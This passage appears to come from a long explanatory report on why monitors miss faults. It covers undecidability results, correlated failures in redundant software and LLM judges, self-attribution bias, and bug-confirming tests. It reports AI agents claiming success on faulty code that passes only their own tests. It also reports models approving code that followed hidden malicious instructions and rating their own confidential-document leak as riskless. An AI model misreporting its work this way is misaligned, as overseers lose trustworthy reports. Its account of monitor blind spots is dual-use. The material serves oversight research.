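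The obstacle also depends on the demand for proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noting that it does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Most practical monitors also work with probabilities. An engineer may trust one without proof because it caught 95 of 100 known faults.

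### An agent that does the opposite

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. The proof is easy to write out for a stopping monitor that predicts what an agent will do.

Suppose a monitor M receives the complete code of any agent, and always returns either "will stop" or "will run forever" after a finite time. Suppose also that M is always right. An engineer could then build an agent D with these instructions:

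1. Run M on D's own code.
2. If M returns "will stop", keep searching forever.
3. If M returns "will run forever", stop at once.

If M returns "will stop", D runs forever, and if M returns "will run forever", D stops. M is wrong about D in either case, so no monitor of this kind can always be right. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after a method that Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets.

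Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the halting result from whether a program stops to what it outputs. For any property of a program's output that some programs have and others lack, no program can decide in every case whether the property holds. "Outputs the complete list of relevant reports" is such a property. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P and then prints a complete list stored in advance. The agent outputs the list if and only if P stops, so a monitor that could judge completeness for every agent could solve the halting problem.

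Both results assume that the monitor must judge every possible agent. A monitor that may return "unknown" can be right whenever it gives a verdict, and it can return "unknown" for D. Many individual agents are also easy to judge. For example, if an agent searches once for each of 40 listed words and then stops, a short proof shows that it will stop, provided every search finishes.

The step limits that developers commonly add to agents remove the difficulty. If an agent may take at most 1,000 steps, a monitor can run a copy until it finishes its work or reaches the limit. The contrary agent D no longer causes a contradiction. To learn M's prediction, D has to run M, and M has to run a copy of D for up to 1,000 steps, which takes M more than 1,000 steps. D reaches its limit before it gets the prediction, so it can't do the opposite.

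Running a copy can fail to predict what the original will do, because the two may receive different inputs if the archive changes, and the language model may make different random choices. The test also shows only whether the agent stops, not whether its list is complete. These are practical difficulties, unrelated to Turing's proof.

Even without a step limit, a monitor can confirm that a program stops by running it and waiting. No general method can confirm that a program never stops, because a program that is still running may yet stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a set semi-decidable if a machine can list its members one by one, and some semi-decidable sets have no method for recognising non-members. The programs that stop form one such set, and the theorems that a system with enough arithmetic can prove form another. This is why a search for a contradiction in such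 a system can find one but cannot show that none exists.

### Observers inside the system they observe

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system evolves deterministically or partly at random.

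*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem in terms of the observer's own state. If two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, the observer cannot tell them apart, and at least one such pair always exists. In the classical case, this is because the observer is part of the whole and has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary. For example, a program with one megabyte of memory cannot hold a different record for every possible state of a computer with a thousand megabytes.

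A monitor usually needs only to separate healthy states from faulty ones, and a single bit may be enough. Some computer memories store an extra bit with every eight, set so that the number of ones among the nine is even. A circuit counts the ones and raises an alarm if the number is odd. It sorts the 512 possible patterns into two groups and cannot distinguish patterns within a group, but it detects every fault that flips exactly one bit, though none that flips two. Breuer's theorem guarantees that some states will look alike to the observer but does not specify which ones, and designers can often arrange for them to be states whose differences do not matter.

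In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts uses a diagonal argument to reach a related result. He treats an observation as an interaction that leaves the observer in a state indicating "yes" or "no", and calls an observation of a property perfect if it gives the right result whatever state the observed system is in. When the observed system is an observer of the same kind, one property it may have is that an observer in its state, applied to itself, indicates "no". If an observer in some state could detect this property perfectly, then, applied to itself, it would have to indicate "yes" exactly when it indicates "no", which is impossible. An observer therefore has properties that it cannot observe perfectly. A second observer may be able to observe them, but it has such properties too.

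Before he reaches this result, Aerts sets a condition that matters more for ordinary monitors. He argues that no one can claim to have observed a property if they know the outcome would have been the same without it. An observer that always indicates "yes" might be right half the time without observing anything. The valve light at Three Mile Island failed this condition without any paradox, because it went out whether the valve had closed or stuck open.

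### Wolpert's inference devices

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an inference device broadly enough to cover instruments that observe, computers that predict and devices that remember. An inference device consists of two functions of the entire history of the universe, u. The setup X(u) describes the device's configuration and the yes-or-no question it is to answer. The conclusion Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be the quantity of interest, such as the number of relevant reports still missing. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?"

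Wolpert proves that for every device there is some two-valued function it cannot infer. One is Γ = −Y, where Y is the device's answer. This function corresponds to the question "Will your answer be no?" A correct answer would require Y = −Y, which is impossible when Y is 1 or −1. The limit holds even if the device has faster hardware, unlimited time, or a program that contains the correct answer.

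A person who must answer this question with "yes" or "no" fails too, and we learn nothing from her failure about what else she knows. Wolpert also proves that for any function that takes at least two values, some device infers it. He remarks that the limits are unavoidable but often irrelevant, because people usually want a device to infer particular functions, not all of them.

His later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), covers pairs of devices. A second device may be able to infer the function that the first cannot infer. But if any setup of one device can occur together with any setup of the other, the two cannot both infer each other's conclusions. If they could, someone could set up device A so that its answer always equals B's, and device B so that its answer is always the opposite of A's. Both setups can occur together, but no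 pair of answers satisfies both.

This means that two monitors that check each other cannot both infallibly predict every answer the other will give. Either could still notice that the other has lost power, returned an impossible reading or missed a known fault.

### Why the archive needs none of these theorems

The archive monitor has to determine whether any relevant reports are missing from the agent's list. Because the archive is finite, reading every report would settle this, and Turing's and Rice's theorems do not rule that out. The monitor does not have to predict its own answer or prove itself consistent, and the agent it watches is not trying to do the opposite of what the monitor predicts.

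One can test the explanation by removing the limits that the theorems describe. If the company moved the monitor to a separate computer, obtained an independent proof that the monitor's logic is consistent, and added an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, the monitor would still receive the same log. By the indistinguishability argument, it could not tell whether the 20 reports on "wastage" exist.

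Now suppose the company lets the original monitor, still subject to all the theorems, run one search for "wastage". The search returns the 20 reports, so the monitor can tell the agent to continue. The search gave the monitor the evidence it lacked, which lifting all the limits of self-reference had not done.

Of these theorems, Breuer's is the most similar to the archive's problem, because it also concerns different situations that leave an observer in the same state. In the theorem, this happens because the observer is part of the system, but an outside observer who received only the log would have the same difficulty. A company that blamed self-reference might replace the monitor with an external or more powerful one and still give it the same evidence.

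### The argument that advanced AI is unmonitorable

In *On Monitorability of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the broader claim that people cannot monitor advanced AI systems accurately enough to reliably predict certain capabilities before they appear. He cites the complexity of such systems, the limits of human understanding, and emergent behaviour, meaning abilities that the designers did not plan and that appear only once a system is large enough or in use. He also proposes ways to work around this limitation.

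Past failures to predict capabilities give good reason to expect surprises, but they show only that the forecasting methods of the time were inadequate. Showing that no method could succeed would require a proof like Turing's, and that proof would have the same restriction as his. Even if no monitor can predict every capability of every possible system, some monitor may still be able to predict a given capability of a given system.

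The premise about human understanding is also weaker than it looks, because people can often check a result without understanding how a system produced it. A customer can notice that the sum in a letter is wrong without knowing how the clerk calculated it. Understanding matters more for a forecast, because there is no outcome yet to check it against.

Yampolskiy's conclusion, even if correct, concerns prediction, and a monitor can be useful without predicting anything, as a smoke detector is. His argument is a real warning about capabilities that would do serious harm the first time they appeared, because detecting them afterward would be too late. It does not show that AI systems are unmonitorable in general, since a monitor may still detect a capability once it is in use, or detect that an agent has deleted a file or left a task half done.

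The argument correctly identifies an asymmetry in capability tests. Solving a problem in a test shows that an AI system can solve it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because it might succeed with a different prompt, better tools or more time.

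## How often a monitor misses what the process missed

The archive's stopping monitor misses all 20 reports on "wastage" because it has exactly the same evidence as the agent. Most monitors depend less on the process they observe. If the clerk's colleague learned only some of her spelling from the clerk's faulty book, she will miss some of the errors that the clerk missed and catch others. The number she misses depends on how far their errors overlap, which psychologists, engineers and AI researchers have modelled and measured.

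### An actor and a rater

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, model how people judge their own decisions by dividing a person into an actor, who makes a decision, and a rater, who estimates the probability that it was right. The mathematics is the same if the actor and rater are different people.

Suppose dots on a screen move right or left with equal probability, and let *d* be +1 for right and −1 for left. The actor receives a noisy sample, drawn from a normal distribution with mean *d* and standard deviation 1, and chooses right if it is positive and left if it is negative. The actor is correct 84% of the time. The rater receives a sample with the same mean and standard deviation. The correlation between the noise in the two samples is ρ (rho). At ρ = 0 the noise is independent, and at ρ = 1 both receive the same number.

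If ρ is 1 and the actor chose "right", the rater's sample is also positive. Positive samples are more probable when the dots move right, so the rater's confidence in the choice is above 50%. A sample close to zero brings it close to 50%, but never below. A rater that reports an error when its confidence falls below 50% will therefore never report one, although the actor is wrong in 16% of trials. Its confidence still has some use, because the choices with the lowest confidence are the most likely to be wrong.

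Suppose ρ is 0, the actor chose "right", and the rater's sample is −1. That sample is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable if the dots move left, but the actor's choice is 0.84/0.16 ≈ 5.3 times as probable if they move right. The odds that the choice was correct are therefore 5.3 to 7.4, a probability of about 42%, so the rater reports an error. If the sample had been −0.5, the rater's confidence in the choice would have been 66%, because the actor is usually correct.

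Fleming and Daw's equations also give the share of the actor's errors that the rater reports at other correlations.

| Correlation ρ | Share of errors reported |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

Even an independent rater misses 43% of the errors, because its sample is as noisy as the actor's. It also wrongly flags about 3% of correct choices.

Sharing evidence does no harm if the rater also has new evidence of its own. In another version of the model, the rater combines the actor's sample with a new one. It reports 67% of the errors, with about the same rate of false alarms. This is better than the independent rater, which has access to the actor's choice but not to the strength of the actor's evidence.

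People often notice a mistake within moments of pressing the wrong key, which they could not do if they judged the decision only by the evidence used to make it. Fleming and Daw therefore argue that people judge their decisions using partly separate evidence. A rival model of confidence in memory predicts that a higher correlation between the two sets of evidence improves self-judgement, because confidence then follows the quality of the decision more closely. Fleming and Daw's model predicts the opposite, and they suggest experiments to decide between the two.

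### Several monitors and the same hard faults

If monitors each miss 10% of faults and their misses are statistically independent, two monitors will both miss 1% of faults and five will all miss 0.001%. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows when this calculation is correct. The paper analyzes how often independently written programs fail on the same input, but its argument also applies to monitors that miss the same fault.

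Let θ (theta) be the probability that a monitor misses a given fault, if we pick the monitor at random from all those that competent teams might build. Some faults are easier to overlook than others, so θ varies from fault to fault. For any one fault, *n* independently built monitors all miss it with probability θ^*n*. The average over all faults is

P(all *n* miss) = E[θ^*n*].

For two monitors this equals

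E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the result if misses are independent. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every fault is equally hard to catch. Eckhardt and Lee consider that unlikely in most applications. Differences in difficulty are enough to make the teams' misses coincide, even if the teams share no textbook and never talk to each other.

Suppose monitors miss 10% of the faults with probability 0.55 each and the other 90% with probability 0.05 each. Their average miss rate is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10%.

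| Number of monitors | All miss the fault | Prediction under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 3.25% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.001% |

The prediction for five monitors is too low by a factor of 500. Hard faults make up 10% of all faults but 55% of those the first monitor misses, so a second monitor misses 32.5% of the faults the first one missed, instead of 10%. After a few monitors, almost all the remaining faults are hard, and each further monitor misses about 55% of them.

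The formula for the clerk's rereading, 10 + 90 × 0.2^*k*, is a special case in which θ is 1 for ten of the errors and 0.2 for the other 90. As the number of readings or monitors grows, E[θ^*n*] approaches the share of faults for which θ is 1. For monitors that can read only the agent's log, θ is 1 for the missing reports on "wastage".

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated their result with a system of program versions that vote, which fails only when a majority of them fail. They had no data on θ, so they assumed that no version fails on about 99% of inputs and that between 1% and 10% of versions fail on each of the rest. A single version then fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Using five versions cuts failures about a hundredfold, but would cut them more than 100,000-fold if the versions failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, rather than the five that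 would be enough under independence.

Voting can increase the number of missed faults. When θ is above one half, most versions are wrong, and adding more makes a wrong majority more likely. If the five monitors in the table voted, they would miss the hard faults 59% of the time, compared with 55% for a single monitor. Acting on any single alarm avoids this problem but lets through the false alarms of all five.

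### A monitor over a monitor

A company that distrusts a monitor may add a second one to check it. If the second monitor's only input is the first one's reports, the data-processing inequality means it cannot provide more information about the process than those reports contain. It can still detect when the reports stop or contradict each other.

A second monitor that examines the process directly can do more, but a general test may exaggerate its value. In the example above, it would catch 90% of a random selection of faults, but only 67.5% of the faults that the first monitor missed, which are the ones the company bought it to catch. A third monitor would catch 48% of the faults that the first two missed. Each additional monitor helps less than the one before, and if θ is 1 for 2% of the faults, at least 2% will get through however many monitors the company adds.

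### Building monitors to fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same general way. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that monitors built by methods A and B miss a given fault, then

P(both miss) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

When two monitors are built by different methods, the variance is replaced by a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of fault. Method A produces monitors that miss 18% of the first kind and 2% of the second, and method B does the reverse, so every monitor misses 10% of faults on average. If both monitors are built by method A, 1.64% of faults get past both of them. If one is built by each method, only 0.36% do, which is less than the 1% that independence would give.

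The gain from using two methods depends on each being strong where the other is weak. A different programming language or a different team does not ensure this, and if both methods are weak on the same faults, the covariance is still positive. Debugging can also make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which testing makes each version more reliable but can reduce the diversity between them.

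The same formula applies to a process and its monitor. Let θ_A be the probability that an agent makes an error on a given task, and θ_B the probability that the monitor would miss it. If both average 10%, 1% of tasks would end in an undetected error if the two were independent. The true figure is higher when the same tasks are difficult for both, because the covariance is then positive.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

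In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority result. The method's supporters generally assumed that independently written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the mid-1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence system. Each program had to calculate 240 intermediate results and decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a separate reference program, which had already been through several million tests in earlier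 work.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so having similar teachers does not explain the overlap. About half of the 45 faults they found occurred in more than one program. Several students, for instance, overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. These faults did not always make programs fail on the same tests. The cosine mistake made more than one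 program fail together on only eight tests.

A second program still helped despite the overlap. A program failed on 702 tests on average, while two programs picked at random failed together on about 13, so adding a second program removed about 98% of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, two of them would have failed together on only 0.4 tests on average, and the second would have removed 99.9% or more.

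Knight and Leveson recommended caution in using N-version programming in systems on which lives depend, but they did not conclude that it is useless. They had tested one small problem, mostly with students who had little professional experience, though the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. The method was long too expensive for other kinds of systems, but according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again.

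### The backup on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off. It carried two units that measured its position and movement, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software. The software came from Ariane 4, a rocket with a different flight path. On Ariane 5, a value related to horizontal speed became too large for the space the program had set aside for it, and the active unit shut down. The main computer could not switch to the backup, because the backup had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The computer then treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles, which threw the rocket off course.

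An identical backup protects against chance failures, such as a broken chip, because both units are unlikely to break at the same time. It doesn't protect against a software fault, because two copies of a program given the same input either both fail or both work. The probability θ of failure on each input is then 0 or 1, so θ² = θ, and two copies fail together as often as a single copy would fail. The inquiry board found that the rocket's designers had concentrated on random hardware failures.

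### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Companies often use one language model to check another, hoping that models from different developers make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on several hundred models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same answer.

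On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

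Part of the overlap may come from the questions, since two unrelated models will both tend to choose a wrong option that is especially tempting. This would change the explanation for the overlap but not the danger for a monitor. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, too, misses coincide simply because some faults are harder than others.

Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models because their correct answers counted as wrong on questions it had missed.

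They also simulated a job market in which every firm uses a randomly selected language model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.75^20 ≈ 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With language models, the share was about 20%. Some of these applicants may have been rightly rejected, but the simulation shows that 20 firms' rankings may add little to one firm's.

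Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. The older measure on which they built, error consistency, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

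If the two models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to include the probability each model gives to each option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

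In a second experiment, nine models judged free-text answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67%, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. So choosing a judge other than the model under test does not by itself remove the bias. The study shows a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

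The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the exact figures may no longer hold. But both found that the overlap grows with accuracy, which gives no reason to expect better models to solve the problem.

### Errors that a model repeats

A language model's output is usually partly random, so one way to check an answer is to ask the same question several times. Semantic entropy, a method published in 2024, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. The entropy is zero if ten answers all mean the same thing, and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits if they fall into five equal groups. High entropy is a sign that the model may be inventing its answer. The method is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

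Resampling uses a model to monitor itself by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability θ, ten independent attempts all produce that answer with probability θ^10. For θ = 0.5 this is 0.1%, so the check will almost always reveal some disagreement. For θ = 0.99 it is 90%, so the model will usually repeat the same mistake ten times and pass the check.

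*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors. In its experiments, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became more common. Error-detection methods also did considerably worse on self-consistent errors. However, these errors often differed between models, and adding internal signals from a second model improved detection. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, because if two models give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, their disagreement still reveals an error the other 40% of the time.

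### When a model rates its own work

A model that checks its own work may also rate it more favourably because it treats the work as its own. This bias differs from a lack of knowledge, since the model may recognise the same error when someone else presents it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites a related effect that Tsui and colleagues (2025) named the self-correction blind spot. The models they studied corrected errors from outside sources but failed to correct identical errors in their own output.

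Khullar and colleagues tested ten models, mainly on code and simulated office work. In the baseline format, the model rates a piece of work included in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other two formats, the work appears to be the model's own, and the model rates it either in the same reply that contains the work or when asked to in the next message.

All ten models rated their own work more favourably in at least some of the tests. This was mostly due to the layout of the conversation, since just telling a model that it had written the code typically moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the work, and giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce it.

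Some of the shifts were large. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. In a simulated office, Claude Opus sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

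Khullar and colleagues tested how well models' ratings of their own code separated code that passed a set of official tests from code that failed. They calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen correct piece of work above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.89 when the model rated the code in the same reply, and 0.92 when it did so in the next message.

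The drop did not appear when the code came from another model. Claude Sonnet 4 rated code written by GPT-5 in the two formats that present the work as the monitor's own, and its AUROC was 0.99 in both.

Developers can easily overlook the bias because they often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. The monitor may do well on these and worse on its own work. Khullar and colleagues studied short, simple tasks and do not know how strong the effect is when an agent works through a long series of steps.

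The researchers considered the failures in the study relatively easy to avoid by showing the work to the model in a new conversation. In the archive, this would help if the agent had approved its rejection of a report because the rejection was its own. It would not help if the model misclassifies "pitting" as a manufacturing defect, because it would make the same mistake in every conversation. A company could tell the two problems apart by having the model rate the same rejections in the original conversation and in a new one, then comparing the ratings with an inspector's. Errors that disappear in the new conversation are probably due to the bias, and those that remain must have another cause, such as shared ignorance.

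### When checking is easier than producing

A strong argument for self-monitors is that checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. Someone who got the factors wrong would probably notice when multiplying them, even though the same mind did both. Similarly, a coding agent can run its program and see that it crashes, though tests it wrote itself may repeat its misunderstanding of the task.

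The probability of an undetected error, E[θ_A θ_B], cannot exceed the monitor's average miss rate, E[θ_B], because θ_A is a probability and so is at most 1. A monitor that would miss 1% of errors on average over all tasks therefore leaves undetected errors on at most 1% of them, however closely its misses follow the process's mistakes. A high correlation between the two is most harmful when the monitor is about as fallible as the process.

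Evidence on language models also shows that a judge can be useful despite the overlap. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the judges' scores rose with the accuracy of the answers as well as with similarity, and accuracy counted for more with more capable judges. Khullar and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.99 when models rated their own code in a new conversation, so a same-model reviewer can distinguish good code from bad almost perfectly on some tasks. Goel and colleagues suggest that the advantage of checking over producing may be even larger when the two models differ.

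How much easier checking is than doing the work depends on what is being checked. Reading one of the agent's 80 reports to confirm that it describes corrosion takes a minute, and a second copy of the agent's model would probably do this well. To confirm that no relevant report is missing, the second copy would have to search the archive at least as thoroughly as the agent should have, so checking completeness is little easier than doing the search properly.

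## Shared standards, triggers and infrastructure

Even if the company gives its archive monitor separate evidence and a model that makes different mistakes from the agent's, the monitor can still miss errors because of how the company has connected it to the agent. The agent may define what counts as success, supply the baseline for comparison, or decide when the monitor runs. The monitor may depend on equipment that fails when the agent does. It may also report that everything is fine when it has received no data.

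### Incorporation bias in medical studies

Researchers measure the accuracy of a medical test by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available judgement of who has the disease. Incorporation bias arises when the test's own result is part of that judgement. The study then partly compares the test with itself, which makes the test look more accurate than it is.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A blood test is positive for 60 of those 100 and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, is 60%, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 90%. A panel of doctors then decides who was ill from each patient's file, which includes the blood test result. In a random half of the cases, the other evidence in the file is conclusive and the panel is right. In the other half, that evidence is inconclusive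 and the panel adopts the blood test's result.

In the inconclusive half, the test is positive for 30 ill patients and 45 healthy ones, and the panel counts exactly these 75 as ill. In the other half, the panel correctly identifies the 50 ill patients. The test is positive for 105 of the 125 patients the panel counts as ill and negative for 830 of the 875 it counts as healthy, so the study reports a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 95%. The test missed 40 ill patients, but the panel recorded half of them as healthy, so the study doesn't count those 20 as missed cases.

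To remedy this, the panel should judge without seeing the test result. It then needs other evidence for the inconclusive cases, such as a biopsy or a later examination, and should record any it still cannot settle as unresolved.

### Software tests that confirm the bug

A software test runs a program on some input and compares the output with an expected value. When a language model writes the test, it may work out the expected value from the program's code. The program then supplies the standard it is tested against, so the test passes whether the code is right or wrong.

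*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes a Java library function that should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if the program stores them in different formats. A faulty version returned "false" when comparing "abc" stored in two formats. A model given this version wrote a test that expects "false", so the test passes on the faulty code and would fail on the corrected code.

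Zhao and colleagues had 11 models write tests for 318 functions with real bugs. They ran each test on the faulty and corrected versions of the function to see whether it confirmed the bug, exposed it or did neither.

| What the model received | Tests that confirm the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Faulty code and a description of its purpose | 3.80% | 3.17% |
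| Only the description | 2.69% | 4.50% |

Models that wrote more bug-exposing tests from corrected code also wrote more bug-confirming tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90. This may be because more capable models follow the code more closely. In the last two rows, the model wrote the description itself, after working out from the faulty code what the function was meant to do. The description helped only when the researchers removed the code, and even then some bugs carried over into it.

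*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compares tests that five models wrote from a task description alone with tests they wrote after faulty code had appeared in the conversation as their own earlier reply. The tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for those written from the description alone. Detection fell by a similar amount when the model received the code in a new conversation, so self-attribution bias is unlikely to be the main cause. Prompting the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests did not close the gap.

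In both arrangements the tests ran at least 95% of the code's lines on average, so line coverage, a common measure of thoroughness, did not reveal how many faults they missed. Konstantinou and colleagues had selected faults that are hard to trigger, which helps to explain the low detection rates. Removing the shared standard helped considerably, but even the tests that did not depend on the code missed three quarters of the faults.

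An agent that refines its code until its own tests pass can report success on faulty work. *TDD-Agent* (2026) found that in most of such an agent's failures, the code passed the agent's tests but failed tests that the researchers had held back.

A company can have a second agent write the tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that this helps only if the second agent does not inherit the first one's interpretation of the task, for example by reading its code, reasoning or tests. It is safer for the second agent to work from the original requirement. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models worked out expected results from plain-language requirements without seeing the code, and their results agreed more with the requirements than with the program. The study covered only ten bugs, and the researchers wrote each requirement after comparing the faulty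 and corrected versions, whereas a company has to write its requirements before it knows where the bugs are.

### Agents that write checks for their own programs

An agent can also write a program that runs without it. Something then has to call the agent back when the program stops working. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested whether agents write checks that do this. The main experiments used Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. The agents improved their programs over many trial runs, and some were told to add a check for each assumption their program relied on. A new version replaced the old one only if it performed the task better, so the procedure did not reward good checks.

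The researchers then froze each program and changed its environment, for instance by swapping the left and right controls of a game. They counted a failure when the program's score over ten runs was less than half its earlier score. A detector missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of those runs.

Two outside detectors provided a comparison for the programs' own checks. A general monitor learned the usual ranges of many simple statistics from 20 normal runs of each program and raised an alarm when a run left those ranges. An outcome rule raised an alarm when successes fell below half the program's usual average. The table gives the results for Codex's programs. Its last column covers changes that needed no alarm because the program still worked.

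| Environment | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by general monitor | Missed by outcome rule | General monitor's unnecessary alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (a submarine rescues divers) | 168 | 52% | 5% | 7% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (an arcade climbing game) | 22 | 55% | 18% | 9% | 58% |
| Autoscaling (adding and removing servers) | 25 | 64% | 0% | 8% | 52% |
| AppWorld (a daily report from several apps) | 28 | 89% | 61% | not available | 40% |
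| Craftax (a survival game) | 8 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 100% |

The general monitor missed far fewer failures in the first three environments, but it detected harmless changes as well as harmful ones. In Craftax it raised an alarm on 68% of days without a change, so its perfect record there means little. The outcome rule did nearly as well or better in Seaquest and Kangaroo, with few unnecessary alarms. AppWorld has no such rule, because a program there cannot observe whether its report is correct.

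Codex could fix most of the failures that its programs did not report. When the researchers called it back without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 such failures in Seaquest and all 92 in autoscaling and AppWorld. These figures include programs that had no checks.

Codex could also write better checks. In a further experiment, the researchers added a paragraph to the instructions explaining that only the checks could call the agent back. The share of failures missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Every new Seaquest program set a deadline for progress in its rescues, which no program written under the standard instructions had done. Without these deadlines, the new programs would have missed 70% of failures. Codex's judgement was therefore good enough, but under the standard instructions it had checked the mechanisms its program used instead of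 the result. Three open-weight models given the same paragraph still missed 84%, 87% and 100% of failures in AppWorld.

### The predictions that failed

Cao and colleagues registered 120 predictions before collecting or analysing the relevant data. Of these, 69 held, 36 failed, 14 remained undetermined, and one held for four of five models. Some of the failed predictions count against the general monitor. The researchers had predicted that it would miss at most 10% of Seaquest failures, but its first two versions missed 42% and 20%, and they revised it before the tests in the table. In Kangaroo it missed 12% of all failures, including those of programs without checks. In Craftax they had predicted that it would raise alarms on at most 5% of unchanged days, but it did so on 68%.

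In other predictions, the researchers underestimated the agents. They expected Codex's checks to miss at least 30% of failures in Seaquest and at least half in AppWorld even after the added paragraph. In an earlier version of the Craftax test, they expected the standard checks to miss at least 30%, but the checks missed 10%. They overestimated the paragraph's effect on the three open models, expecting it to help all of them when it helped only one. Mistral-Medium-3.5's miss rate rose from 51% to 87%, partly because half of its earlier programs had raised an alarm every day and so caught every failure by default.

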